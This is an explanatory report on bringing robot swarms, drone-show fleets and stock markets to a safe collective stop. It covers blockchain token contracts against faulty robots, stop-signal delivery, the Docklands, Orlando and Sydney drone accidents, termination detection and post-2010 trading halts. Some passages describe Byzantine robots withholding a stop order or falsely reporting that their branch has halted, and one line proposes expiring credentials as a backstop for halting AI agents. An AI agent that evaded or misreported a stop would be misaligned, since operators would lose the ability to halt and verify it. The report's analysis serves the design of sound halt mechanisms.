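Bitcoin-style blockchains use a lot of computing power because participants compete to solve puzzles for the right to add a block. The 2018 and 2020 studies used this method in simulation. For the real robots in 2023, Strobel and colleagues switched to "proof of authority", in which a fixed list of robots may add blocks without solving puzzles. On a small test swarm, the blockchain software raised average processor use from 5.3% to 31.3% and memory use after an hour from 24.7% to 40.5%. The blockchain itself took up 73.6 megabytes after ten hours with 120 simulated robots, a small fraction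 of a 16-gigabyte card.

Delay is a more serious drawback. The robots added at most one block every 15 seconds. Zhao and colleagues used an interval of two seconds, but shorter intervals lead to more forks when robots are often out of contact. In the 2018 study, where blocks took about 17 seconds, the contract used only entries with six confirmations, which took about 102 seconds, to avoid acting on a fork that might later disappear. The researchers deal with the delay by keeping urgent decisions off the blockchain. A robot avoids collisions by itself and uses the contract for matters that can wait.

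Robots that lose contact with the rest cause forks and further delay. The 2023 system still reached agreement when eight robots shared an arena so large that each spent most of its time out of range of all the others. Proposed remedies for longer separations are having the robots gather from time to time or sending drones to carry the record between groups.

Blockchain methods have no remedy for a Byzantine majority. With proof of authority, whoever controls more than half of the listed robots controls the record. If the robots lose synchronization, as they often do in a moving swarm, the stricter one-third limit described earlier applies, as Zhao and colleagues note.

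### When the whole swarm shares the fault

Like W-MSR and the immune-inspired method, the token contract derives its standard from the swarm itself. The first round matters most because the contract accepts every reading in that round.

The sources disagree about how far a later reading may stray from the estimate. The 2023 paper gives a limit of 20 points, but Zakir and colleagues report that paper's limit as 10. The smaller figure fits the published results better. If a quarter of the robots send 0% and the rest send 25%, the first estimate is 18.75%, so the 0% readings would pass a 20-point limit in every later round, but in the experiments the robots sending them stopped earning rewards.

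With a limit of 10 points, the rule gives the following outcomes for 24 robots, assuming that every correct robot reads exactly 25%:

| Robots sending 0% | First estimate | Readings of 0% in the next round | Readings of 25% in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.6% | Rejected | Accepted |
| 12 | 12.5% | Rejected | Rejected |
| 15 | 9.4% | Accepted | Rejected |
| 24 | 0% | Accepted | None sent |

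Real readings scatter, so the boundaries are less sharp in practice. But Zakir and colleagues found that the filter fails when half of the initial swarm is Byzantine. The estimate sank towards zero, and correct robots that joined later couldn't raise it again.

The last row is a common-cause fault, and it could easily happen. Strobel and colleagues give several reasons why a single robot might report 0%, including a software crash that leaves its estimate at the starting value. All the robots run the same software, so the same crash could affect all of them. If it did, every robot would get its stake back, and the estimate would be stable from the start. The contract would declare agreement after three rounds, the minimum, on a figure that is off by 25 percentage points.

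A robot that escapes a shared fault loses tokens for differing from the rest. Suppose that 15 of 16 robots mistake every third black tile for a white one. They read 50% white (the true 25% plus a third of the remaining 75%), while the sixteenth correctly reads 25%. The first estimate is 48.4%. In the next round the correct robot is more than 23 points away, which exceeds either version of the limit, so it loses its 40 tokens and the others gain about 2.7 each. W-MSR would also ignore this robot's reading, but only for that round. Under the contract the loss carries over, and the only robot with a working sensor soon has too few tokens to report.

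The newer designs help in some cases. The detection method of Zakir and colleagues treats near-identical readings from three or more robots as a sign of collusion, so it should notice a crash that makes every robot report exactly 0%. It would probably miss a shared sensor error, because the readings would still vary from robot to robot. Pacheco and colleagues propose building the swarm from robots with different owners, to avoid a shared bias in design, manufacture or programming. This is the best remedy because it addresses the cause. But every robot must still run the same contract, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

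Strobel and colleagues note that the 2020 contract could reject all readings from then on if the floor suddenly changed, for instance because black and white tiles swapped colours. Every robot would be working correctly, so excluding robots would achieve nothing. The researchers suggest that the contract should always accept a minimum number of readings. A round in which it rejects nearly all readings would also be a useful trigger for a halt, since it shows that the problem isn't one bad robot.

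### Could the contract carry a stop signal for the whole swarm?

None of these studies tested a group-wide stop, but they contain most of the parts needed for one. The 2020 contract has a true-or-false entry that records whether the swarm has agreed on an estimate, and each robot checks it every 45 seconds. When the entry turns true, the robots stop sending readings, though they keep driving. A stop flag would be a second entry of this kind, with a rule for who may set it and a routine that brings each robot to a safe state.

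The designer would have to include the flag from the beginning. Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), the researchers' own summary for general readers, explains that no one can "manipulate or stop" a smart contract's code. This protects the flag from a Byzantine robot that tries to delete it, but it also prevents an operator from adding one in an emergency. Each robot still controls its own motors, so a robot with broken or hacked control software can read the flag correctly and keep driving.

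If the robots set the flag by vote, the threshold must be high enough that Byzantine robots can't stop the swarm for no reason, and low enough that they can't prevent a stop by abstaining. In a swarm of 24 with up to seven Byzantine robots, any threshold from 8 to 17 votes meets both conditions. A low threshold makes sense where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. Voting should also be free, or the lone correct robot in the sensor example couldn't afford to raise the alarm.

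Block delay makes the flag slow. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 75 metres in the 15 seconds between blocks, and 510 metres if it waits 102 seconds for six confirmations. It is sensible for each robot to stop as soon as it has received enough signed votes, before they are in a block. The stop then depends on the signatures, much as it would if the signal were sent by radio. The blockchain is better suited to the restart, which can wait until every robot has the same record of the decision.

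A split network causes worse problems. If 16 of the 24 robots set the flag while the other eight are out of range, those eight carry on until the groups meet. The smaller group can't reliably set the flag for itself either. Under the 2023 rules for proof of authority, a robot in a swarm of 24 may sign only one block in every 13, so eight isolated robots can add at most eight blocks. After that, possibly only two minutes into the separation, they can't record any new votes.

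Even if the eight set the flag in time and stop, they adopt the larger group's longer chain when the two groups meet, and in that chain the flag was never set. Their votes go back into the queue, and the flag stays unset for all 24 robots until a new block includes those votes. In the meantime, the stopped robots would start moving again unless their own software keeps them halted until it finds a confirmed order to restart. A robot could also stop by itself whenever it has received no new block for some time, which would halt robots in isolated groups but also cause many unnecessary stops.

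The reward system can also work against a partial stop. The contract of Pacheco and colleagues is designed to penalise inactivity. Each agreement creates new tokens for the robots that voted with the majority, so the share held by silent robots shrinks. If the whole swarm halts, no agreements take place and no robot loses voting power. But robots quarantined while the others keep voting would return with less voting power, even if none of them was faulty.

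A vote also requires robots that can detect the problem. When every sensor has the same error, the readings agree and nothing prompts a robot to vote for a stop. Someone outside the swarm who holds a key that the contract accepts would have to set the flag. That gives one person or organisation the central control that these systems were meant to avoid.

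## How is a whole robot swarm brought to a safe stop?

Drone light shows have the central control that the blockchain designers hoped to avoid. A pilot at a ground station can stop hundreds of drones with one command. Regulators and operators call these fleets swarms, although each drone flies its own programmed path and ignores its neighbours. Accidents at these shows are the best evidence of what happens when someone has to stop a large group of robots, because the drones were mostly in working order.

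### Three ways to deliver a stop

The simplest method is a broadcast, in which one transmitter sends the stop signal directly to every robot. If the signal takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, a robot moving at 10 metres per second travels one metre before receiving it. But a broadcast can't reach a robot that is out of range, and it depends on one transmitter.

In a relay, each robot that receives the stop order repeats it to its neighbours, so the order can travel beyond the transmitter's range. If the order crosses 20 hops at 0.1 seconds each, it takes 2 seconds to reach the last robot, which travels 20 metres in that time at 10 metres per second. The robots also stop at different times, which can bring them too close together. If a line of robots is driving towards the source of the signal, the one in front stops first and the next stops 0.1 seconds later, a metre closer to it. Light-show drones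 may fly only 1.5 metres apart, so they would lose two-thirds of the gap. To prevent this, the order can include a time, at least 2 seconds ahead, at which all the robots stop together. They all travel at least 20 metres before stopping, but they keep their spacing if their clocks agree.

The third method is to give each robot a permission to move that expires unless the operator renews it. The operator halts the swarm by ending the renewals. If the permission lasts one second and the operator renews it every second, all the robots stop within a second of losing contact, after travelling at most 10 metres. This works even if the transmitter breaks down, but anyone who jams the radio can also stop a healthy swarm.

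Ordinary radio losses cause false stops too. Suppose each of 500 drones misses 1% of its renewals at random and stops at the first miss. The chance that a drone receives all 600 renewals in a ten-minute show is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24%, so only about one drone would finish. If a drone stops only after missing three renewals in a row, about one show in four has a false stop. But the swarm then takes up to three seconds to stop, and in that time a drone can travel 30 metres, further than with the relay.

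With any of these methods, a robot that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs another 10 metres to stop. It makes sense to use a broadcast because it is fast, with a lapsing permission as a backup. Expiring credentials could serve as that backup for AI agents.

### The safe state depends on the machine

A ground robot can usually stop where it is. A fixed-wing aircraft would fall if it stopped in the air, so it has to circle or land. A drone with four rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts.

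The drones that crashed at Melbourne's Docklands in July 2023 had several ways to stop. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the accident, and the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025) describes the pilot's main options:

| Command | What the drone does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Holds its position and height until the next command | The motors must be strong enough for the wind, and the battery lasts about 26 minutes at most |
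| Return to launch | Flies back to its launch position | If the whole swarm returns at once, collisions are likely |
| Land | Comes straight down from where it is | Over water, the drone sinks |
| Kill switch | Stops its motors immediately | The drone falls |

A mass return is dangerous because these drones have no sensors for avoiding one another. During the show, they stay apart only because each one follows its path on time. A return order replaces those paths with new ones that nobody has checked for crossings. For example, two drones might hover at neighbouring corners of a square, each with its launch position at the diagonally opposite corner. If they fly back at the same height and speed, they collide in the middle.

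A mass landing can also cause collisions. The Docklands drones took off in ten layers of 50, stacked above the launch area. If a drone descends while another is still hovering beneath it, they collide. The pilot could bring the layers down one at a time, starting at the bottom, but the top layer must then hover the longest.

Even the kill switch can be the right choice if the ground below is empty. Ignoring air resistance, a drone takes about five seconds to fall from 122 metres, and if it was moving horizontally at 10 metres per second, it lands about 50 metres away. The Docklands operator's rules called for an exclusion zone of 70 metres around a show at that height.

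The drones could also stop automatically, without the pilot. A drone that crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show area, tried to return, and its motors shut down if it stayed outside. The Australian aviation regulator had approved the operation on condition that the drones also had a suitable failsafe for a lost data link. Such a failsafe works much like a lapsing permission.

### Docklands: the stop command came too late

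The 500 drones in the Docklands fleet were to fly from a wharf to a show area over the harbour. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch, which begins with a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones have errors for being out of position |
| About 18:31:10 | The number has risen to 123 |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts to move towards the show area |
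| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to loiter, but has not selected any drones, so the command fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second loiter command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot then shuts off its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

In all, 427 drones ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236 of them.

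The drones received the loiter command, but it did not bring them to a safe stop. At roughly the time the command arrived, the wind reached 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the limit. The manufacturer concluded that the drones sank towards the harbour while still in loiter mode because their motors could no longer hold them up. The ATSB summary instead attributes most of the losses to failsafe modes, but the screen recording supports the manufacturer's account, because it shows most drones still in loiter mode when contact broke off. The evidence is incomplete because the manufacturer had flight logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water.

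The investigators traced the accident to the wind and found no sign of interference with satellite positioning or a hostile takeover. Up to ten drones reported autopilot failures, and the pilot had never before seen more than one at a time. This was a common-cause fault, so replacing those drones with new ones of the same model would not have helped, because the new ones would have had the same motors and faced the same wind.

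The warning system was designed for faults in individual drones. If a drone was out of position, the pilot was supposed to watch it and bring it back only if it kept drifting away. None of the error rules the ATSB lists depends on how many drones have the same error, so 123 drones out of position amounted to 123 minor warnings. A rule such as "land everything if more than 5% of the drones are out of position" would have applied within about 15 seconds of take-off.

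The software also estimated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed, and soon after launch it displayed an estimate of 9.9 metres per second. It gave no alert, and neither pilot knew the display existed. The pilot in command later said they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the estimate. A landing order before 18:31:11 would probably have saved most of the fleet, because the wind was only slightly over the limit and the drones were still above the wharf.

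The operator's wind plan set a limit of 7.9 metres per second, measured five minutes before launch, but the plan wasn't part of the checklists. The crew took their last reading on the ground 13 minutes before launch, and it was 7 metres per second. They were also under pressure because the harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, a client was waiting for an answer, and a new chief executive had come to watch. Such pressure is a good argument for having software apply the stop rule automatically.

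The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, and it now sends up a single drone to test the wind. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alert.

### Orlando and Sydney: carrying on, and stopping in two stages

On 21 December 2024, the pilot of a drone show in Orlando, Florida, decided against a stop. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened. The show was planned for 500 drones, but two still had errors after a reboot and the crew removed them. The others took off in uneven layers and collided as they moved to their first formation. One flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he needed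 open-heart surgery.

The drones were flying on wrong data because the crew had not sent them the file with the final flight paths. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account of the final report, adds that the show's centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. The heading was also off by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. This did no harm if the other two were the ones the crew had removed. The NTSB named the pilot's failure to place the centre correctly as the probable cause. A replacement drone would have received the same wrong data, so this too was a common-cause fault.

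The pilot could have paused the show after the collisions, but he judged it safer to continue because of the drones' flight paths and because pausing and recovering the airborne drones involved too many steps. About 48 drones had come down, and the remaining 450 or so finished the show and landed without further accidents. This doesn't prove him right, since the drones kept flying closer to the audience than planned. But a stop that takes many steps is of little use to a pilot. At Docklands, the first loiter command failed because a selection was missing, so an emergency stop should apply to all drones by default.

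At both shows, the first signs of trouble appeared while the drones were still near their launch positions. This is the best time to stop, because the drones can come almost straight down and have not yet reached the show area.

A stop in flight appears to have worked better at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026. The operator, SkyMagic, described the incident in a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. A change in radio frequency after take-off made some drones' positions less accurate, and those drones began failsafe landings. The pilots stopped the whole fleet in the air, assessed the situation, and then sent the unaffected drones home. They had time to do this because most of the drones, unlike those at Docklands, could still hold their position. Of up to 1,000 drones, 89 fell into the water, and nobody was hurt. SkyMagic did not say in the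 statement whether the drones returned all at once or in groups.

The failsafe landings show how two safety rules can work against each other. According to the operator's statement in *Десятки дронов рухнули на глазах у зрителей во время шоу в Сиднее* (2026), a report on the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, some of the landing drones reached the geofence, shut off automatically and fell. The geofence kept them inside the safety area, but it turned controlled landings into falls. This is the operator's own account, not an independent finding, and the ATSB was still gathering information when the first reports appeared.

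### Robots that pass on the alarm

At these shows, people had to notice the trouble before they could decide to stop the fleet. *Collective Conditioned Reflex* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested a way for robots to warn one another. The method is named for its similarity to a reflex, in which muscles react before the signal reaches the brain.

Each robot uses a simple physics model to predict where its last command should have taken it. Its emergency score E is the squared difference between that prediction and where it actually ended up, averaged over recent steps. A robot that hits an unseen obstacle or a gust of wind gets a high score, which it sends to the robots within radio range.

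The robots learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, and the method adds an extra term to it. For robot i and a neighbour j at distance d, the extra reward is

λ (Eⱼ − Eᵢ) h / (1 + d),

where h is how much further from j's position robot i has just moved, and λ sets how much safety counts compared with the task. If the neighbour's score is higher, robot i gains by moving away from it and loses by moving closer.

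The researchers tested the method in a simple two-dimensional simulation with three emergencies, using three standard learning algorithms. The table gives the average over the three algorithms.

| Emergency | Share of time in danger, without → with the method | Task success, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden obstacle | 50% → 18% | 24% → 64% |
| Turbulence | 51% → 23% | 97% → 74% |
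| Strong wind | 21% → 18% | 76% → 81% |

The method helped most clearly with the hidden obstacle. With one of the algorithms, all the robots hit the obstacle repeatedly when the method was not used, but only the first two hit it when the method was used, and the others avoided it without ever having sensed it. In turbulence, the method made the robots safer, but they reached their target less often because they avoided an area they could have crossed. In strong wind, one of the three algorithms was less safe with the method than without it. On average, the robots spent 38% less time in danger with the method than when dangerous steps were simply penalised.

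The emergency score compares each robot with a physical prediction rather than with its neighbours, so it can be high for every robot at once, as it probably would have been at Docklands. But the extra reward depends only on differences between scores. If every robot has a score of 4, then Eⱼ − Eᵢ = 0 for every pair and the reward disappears. The method therefore teaches robots to leave a dangerous place, but not to stop when the danger is everywhere. An operator could use the same scores to halt the swarm when their average passes a threshold, although He and colleagues did not test this.

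### How to establish that every robot has stopped

After sending a stop order, an operator still needs to know whether all the robots have obeyed it. This is a case of what computer scientists call distributed termination detection, the problem of establishing that every member of a system has finished when no member can see the whole system.

A swarm that isn't moving may be stuck rather than safely stopped. *Cooperation of Multiple Autonomous Robots and Analysis of Their Swarm Behavior* (2019) distinguishes termination, in which robots stop as intended, from deadlock, in which they are stuck. In its example, four rooms in a ring have space for one robot each. If every room is occupied and each robot is waiting for the next room, none can move. Once somebody removes one robot, another can drive into the empty room, which could endanger a rescuer who mistook the deadlock for a halt.

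Usually, each robot reports its state and some mechanism combines the reports. But a simple count of "stopped" reports can be wrong. Robot A may stop and report while a message from robot B giving it a new task is still on its way. Robot B then stops and reports, which completes the count, but the message arrives and robot A starts again.

Friedemann Mattern's four-counter method, from the 1980s, can confirm that a whole swarm has stopped. Each robot counts the messages it has sent and received. A collector asks every robot for its state and counts, adds up the sent and received totals, then repeats the process. If all the robots are idle in both rounds and all four totals are equal, no message is left that could restart a robot. One round isn't enough because the robots answer at different times, so the totals may match by chance.

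An emergency halt is easier to confirm if each stopped robot ignores every message except an authenticated order to restart. Its "stopped" report then remains true until that order comes, so one report per robot is enough. If the reports travel back along the same 20 hops as the order, the operator gets confirmation after about 4 seconds at the earliest.

Missing reports are harder to deal with because the operator can't tell what a silent robot is doing. The Docklands ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds, and any of them might have been hovering, drifting or under water. If robots run on lapsing permissions, the operator knows that a silent robot with a working timer has stopped by the time its last permission runs out. This is a strong reason to use lapsing permissions even if a broadcast is faster.

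Designers can also check before deployment that a swarm will always finish. The 2019 paper does this by model checking, in which a program goes through every possible sequence of events. Every sequence must lead to a point where all n robots have finished. This condition is written AF (φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ), where φᵢ means that robot i has reached its final action. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots, so 20 robots with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states. To limit this, the paper divides the robots' routes into short sections and checks those.

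Such a check can find robots that never finish, even without a deadlock. In another example from the paper, four robots keep circling through the rooms, and a fifth may wait forever for a gap. If the operator ordered every robot to complete its route and then stop, the fifth might never finish. An emergency order should therefore make robots stop where they are, if that is safe, and not depend on their finishing a task.

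A temporary hierarchy, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' system, makes the order and the reports easier to organise. Each robot takes orders from one robot above it and passes up a single report for itself and all the robots below it. If the top robot is in the middle of a swarm 20 hops across, the order needs only about ten hops, which halves the delay to one second and the distance travelled to 10 metres.

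The disadvantage of a hierarchy is that each robot depends on the one above it. If the top robot has four equal branches below it and the first robot in one of them fails, about a quarter of the swarm misses the order until the hierarchy repairs itself. A Byzantine robot in that position could hold back the order or falsely report that its whole branch has stopped. When every robot repeats the order to all its neighbours, one failed robot rarely blocks it. The stop order should therefore go out over every available link, and the hierarchy should only collect the reports that robots have stopped, so that a broken branch delays only the confirmation.

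## How do the trading halts adopted after the 2010 flash crash work, and have they worked?

A stock exchange is easier to stop safely than a drone fleet, because orders can wait in a computer while drones can fall. Deciding when to halt trading and for how long is harder, because traders who expect a halt may trade differently before it starts.

The present US rules mostly go back to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators investigated it together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staffs published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the report's summary.

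### What happened on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

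| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, start to unload what they have bought; the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses the E-mini for five seconds |
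| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady, and the E-mini begins to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares continue to collapse |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The 9% rule made the program's selling speed depend on how much other traders were trading. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. When high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though no new buyers have appeared, and the program sells faster. An earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, but this one took 20 minutes.

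Just before the pause, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. Traders had been exchanging about 4,000 contracts a second, so this was enough for roughly a quarter of a second of trading.

The pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes in a footnote. Many traders leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger another. If the exchange's computer finds that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a per cent, it stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and after five seconds an auction sets a new price.

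In staff slides presented that month, the SEC and CFTC (2010) dated the start of the rebound to this pause. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the rebound, since low prices also attract buyers. But the pause gave buyers time to arrive, and nobody had to work out who was at fault before it could begin.

Individual shares went through a second crisis, which traders' own safety devices made worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move. Each pause was sensible for the firm, which needed to check its data and its risks. But when many of these firms withdrew at once, few buyers were left, while ordinary investors' sell orders kept arriving. Some of these orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at, and shares sold for a penny. Other shares traded at $100,000.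 The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that had been made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price.

A market-wide halt stops buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas pauses that each participant triggers on its own may mainly stop the participants that were keeping the system stable.

### Could removing one trader have prevented it?

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said of the joint report's findings, "There was no one culprit." The evidence mostly supports him, though the sell program comes close to being one.

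Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 E-mini contracts, and investors who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. The sell program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, more than the entire 30,000 gap between sales and purchases. The crash might well not have happened if the program had sold more slowly. But the program followed its instructions exactly, and it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts without causing another collapse, mostly while prices were rising. Its selling was dangerous only in combination with the thin market and the other traders' reactions. The crash was therefore largely an interaction fault, though one member contributed far more than the rest.

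CME rejected the focus on the seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange called the seller's orders legitimate and said they made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. The percentage is correct but not very informative, because much of the remaining volume consisted of traders passing contracts to one another. Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the seller's program was a red herring. Nanex claimed that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

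High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts involved, for 6 May and the three days before. They identified high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the earlier days, then compared second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in price. The relationship was the same during the crash as before it, so a check for departures from normal behaviour would have cleared these traders. The combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

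Selling pressure also spread from Chicago to the stock exchanges through traders who buy futures and sell the matching shares whenever the two prices diverge. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present suggestive evidence that this trade then broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in one market. The broker Themis Trading quotes an interpretation of Menkveld's results in which the crash resulted from agents' interaction and can't be attributed to any single agent.

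In April 2015, US prosecutors blamed the crash on Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can trade with them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his spoofing is a poor explanation of the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without causing a crash. A stressed market and one badly designed sale explain the data without him. Excluding him from the market would have been right for other reasons, but it probably wouldn't have changed the crash much.

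### From single-share pauses to price bands

The market-wide circuit breakers in force in 2010 did not halt trading during the flash crash, because the market fell by about 9% and the first threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered them, because the rules of the time required a 20% fall to halt trading after 2:30 p.m., as described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

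Regulators began with individual stocks. From June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 stock stopped nationwide for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to stocks in the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some funds. The pause began only after a trade had gone through at the bad price, so one mistyped order could trigger it.

The exchanges therefore proposed price bands that prevent such trades. The SEC describes this "limit up-limit down" (LULD) plan as the replacement for the earlier pauses. It approved the plan as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current settings.

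The bands lie a fixed percentage above and below a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the last five minutes. For a $50 share they work out as follows:

| Type of share and time of day | Width | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 or Russell 1000 share, until 3:35 p.m. | 5% | $47.50 | $52.50 |
| The same share, last 25 minutes | 10% | $45.00 | $55.00 |
| Most other shares, all day | 10% | $45.00 | $55.00 |

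Originally the bands were also twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) ended the doubling.

Suppose the $50 share belongs to the S&P 500 and heavy selling begins at noon.

1. Sellers lower their offers until the best one in the country is $47.50, the lower band. This starts a "limit state", which lasts up to 15 seconds. Nobody can trade below $47.50, but buyers can still buy at that price.
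2. If buyers take all the offers at $47.50, or the sellers cancel them, trading continues normally. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere.
3. During the pause, traders enter and cancel orders, but no trades take place.
4. The listing exchange reopens the share with an auction at the price that lets the most shares change hands. Suppose sellers offer 4,000 shares at any price and 3,000 more at $47 or above, while buyers want 5,000 at up to $47 and 2,000 more at up to $46. At $46 only 4,000 shares would trade, but at $47 it would be 5,000, so the share reopens at $47.
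5. The auction price becomes the new reference price, which puts the new bands at $44.65 and $49.35.

A pause must also allow for the lower price being right. If a company announces that its main product has failed, its shares may be worth $40. The reopening auction can't go straight to that price, because its floor is 5% below the band, at about $45.13. Each time there are too few buyers at the floor, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the floor by about $2.38. An auction at $40 therefore becomes possible after three extensions, 20 minutes after the pause began.

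Because the reference price follows the market, a falling price triggers a pause only if it falls quickly. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average equals the price two and a half minutes ago. A $50 share reaches the lower band only if it loses about $2.50 in that time, or roughly $1 a minute. If it lost 25 cents a minute instead, it would fall by $15, or 30%, in an hour without a pause.

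Most limit states end quickly, without a trading pause. Of the 97,195 limit states in 2025, 11.1% led to a pause. The LULD Plan reports 10,763 pauses that year, about 43 per trading day, and its committee saw no need to change the price bands.

The latest change extends the system to the night. In August 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which should start on 6 December 2026. The bands are based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and its last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $48, its bands are $38.40 and $60. The bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not cause an automatic pause. The listing exchange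 can still halt the share if it judges this necessary, but the share then can't reopen until the night session is over, because the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be around by then.

### Thresholds for the whole market

Exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 and have changed them several times since, usually because the thresholds no longer suited the market.

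| Year of the rule | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow Jones index (12% or 19% at the time) | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1996 | The same number of points (by then 4.5% or 7%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% of the Dow | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the time |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

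The early rules show that a trigger can become too sensitive if nobody updates it. They halted trading when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points, which became a smaller percentage decline as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997, a 4.5% decline halted the market for the first time, and the Dow reached the second threshold soon after trading resumed. The industry considered both falls too small to justify a halt, and the SEC approved percentage thresholds instead.

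Under the 2012 rules, the exchanges compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. If it closed at 6,000, the thresholds are 5,580 (a 7% fall), 5,220 (13%) and 4,800 (20%). The first two do not halt trading from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so that the market can close normally at 4 p.m., but a 20% fall ends trading at any time.

On 6 May 2010 the main indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5 to 6%, so the current 7% threshold would have stopped trading at around 2:45 p.m. Trading would have resumed at about 3:00, by which time most shares had recovered without a halt. The halt would have delayed the recovery but prevented most of the trades at absurd prices.

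The exchanges considered several other measures for the trigger, including the E-mini. They stayed with an index because one large order can briefly distort the price of a single product, as it did in 2010. The index's publisher calculates it in three separate places, but when the SEC made the rules permanent in 2022, there was no fully independent backup. An error in the index could therefore halt the whole market needlessly or prevent a necessary halt. The publisher said it planned to have an outside body run a second calculation.

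### Why every trading venue must stop together

The same US share trades on many exchanges and private venues. If only one halts trading, orders go to the others, where there may be fewer buyers. This happened on a small scale in 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules while other venues carried on.

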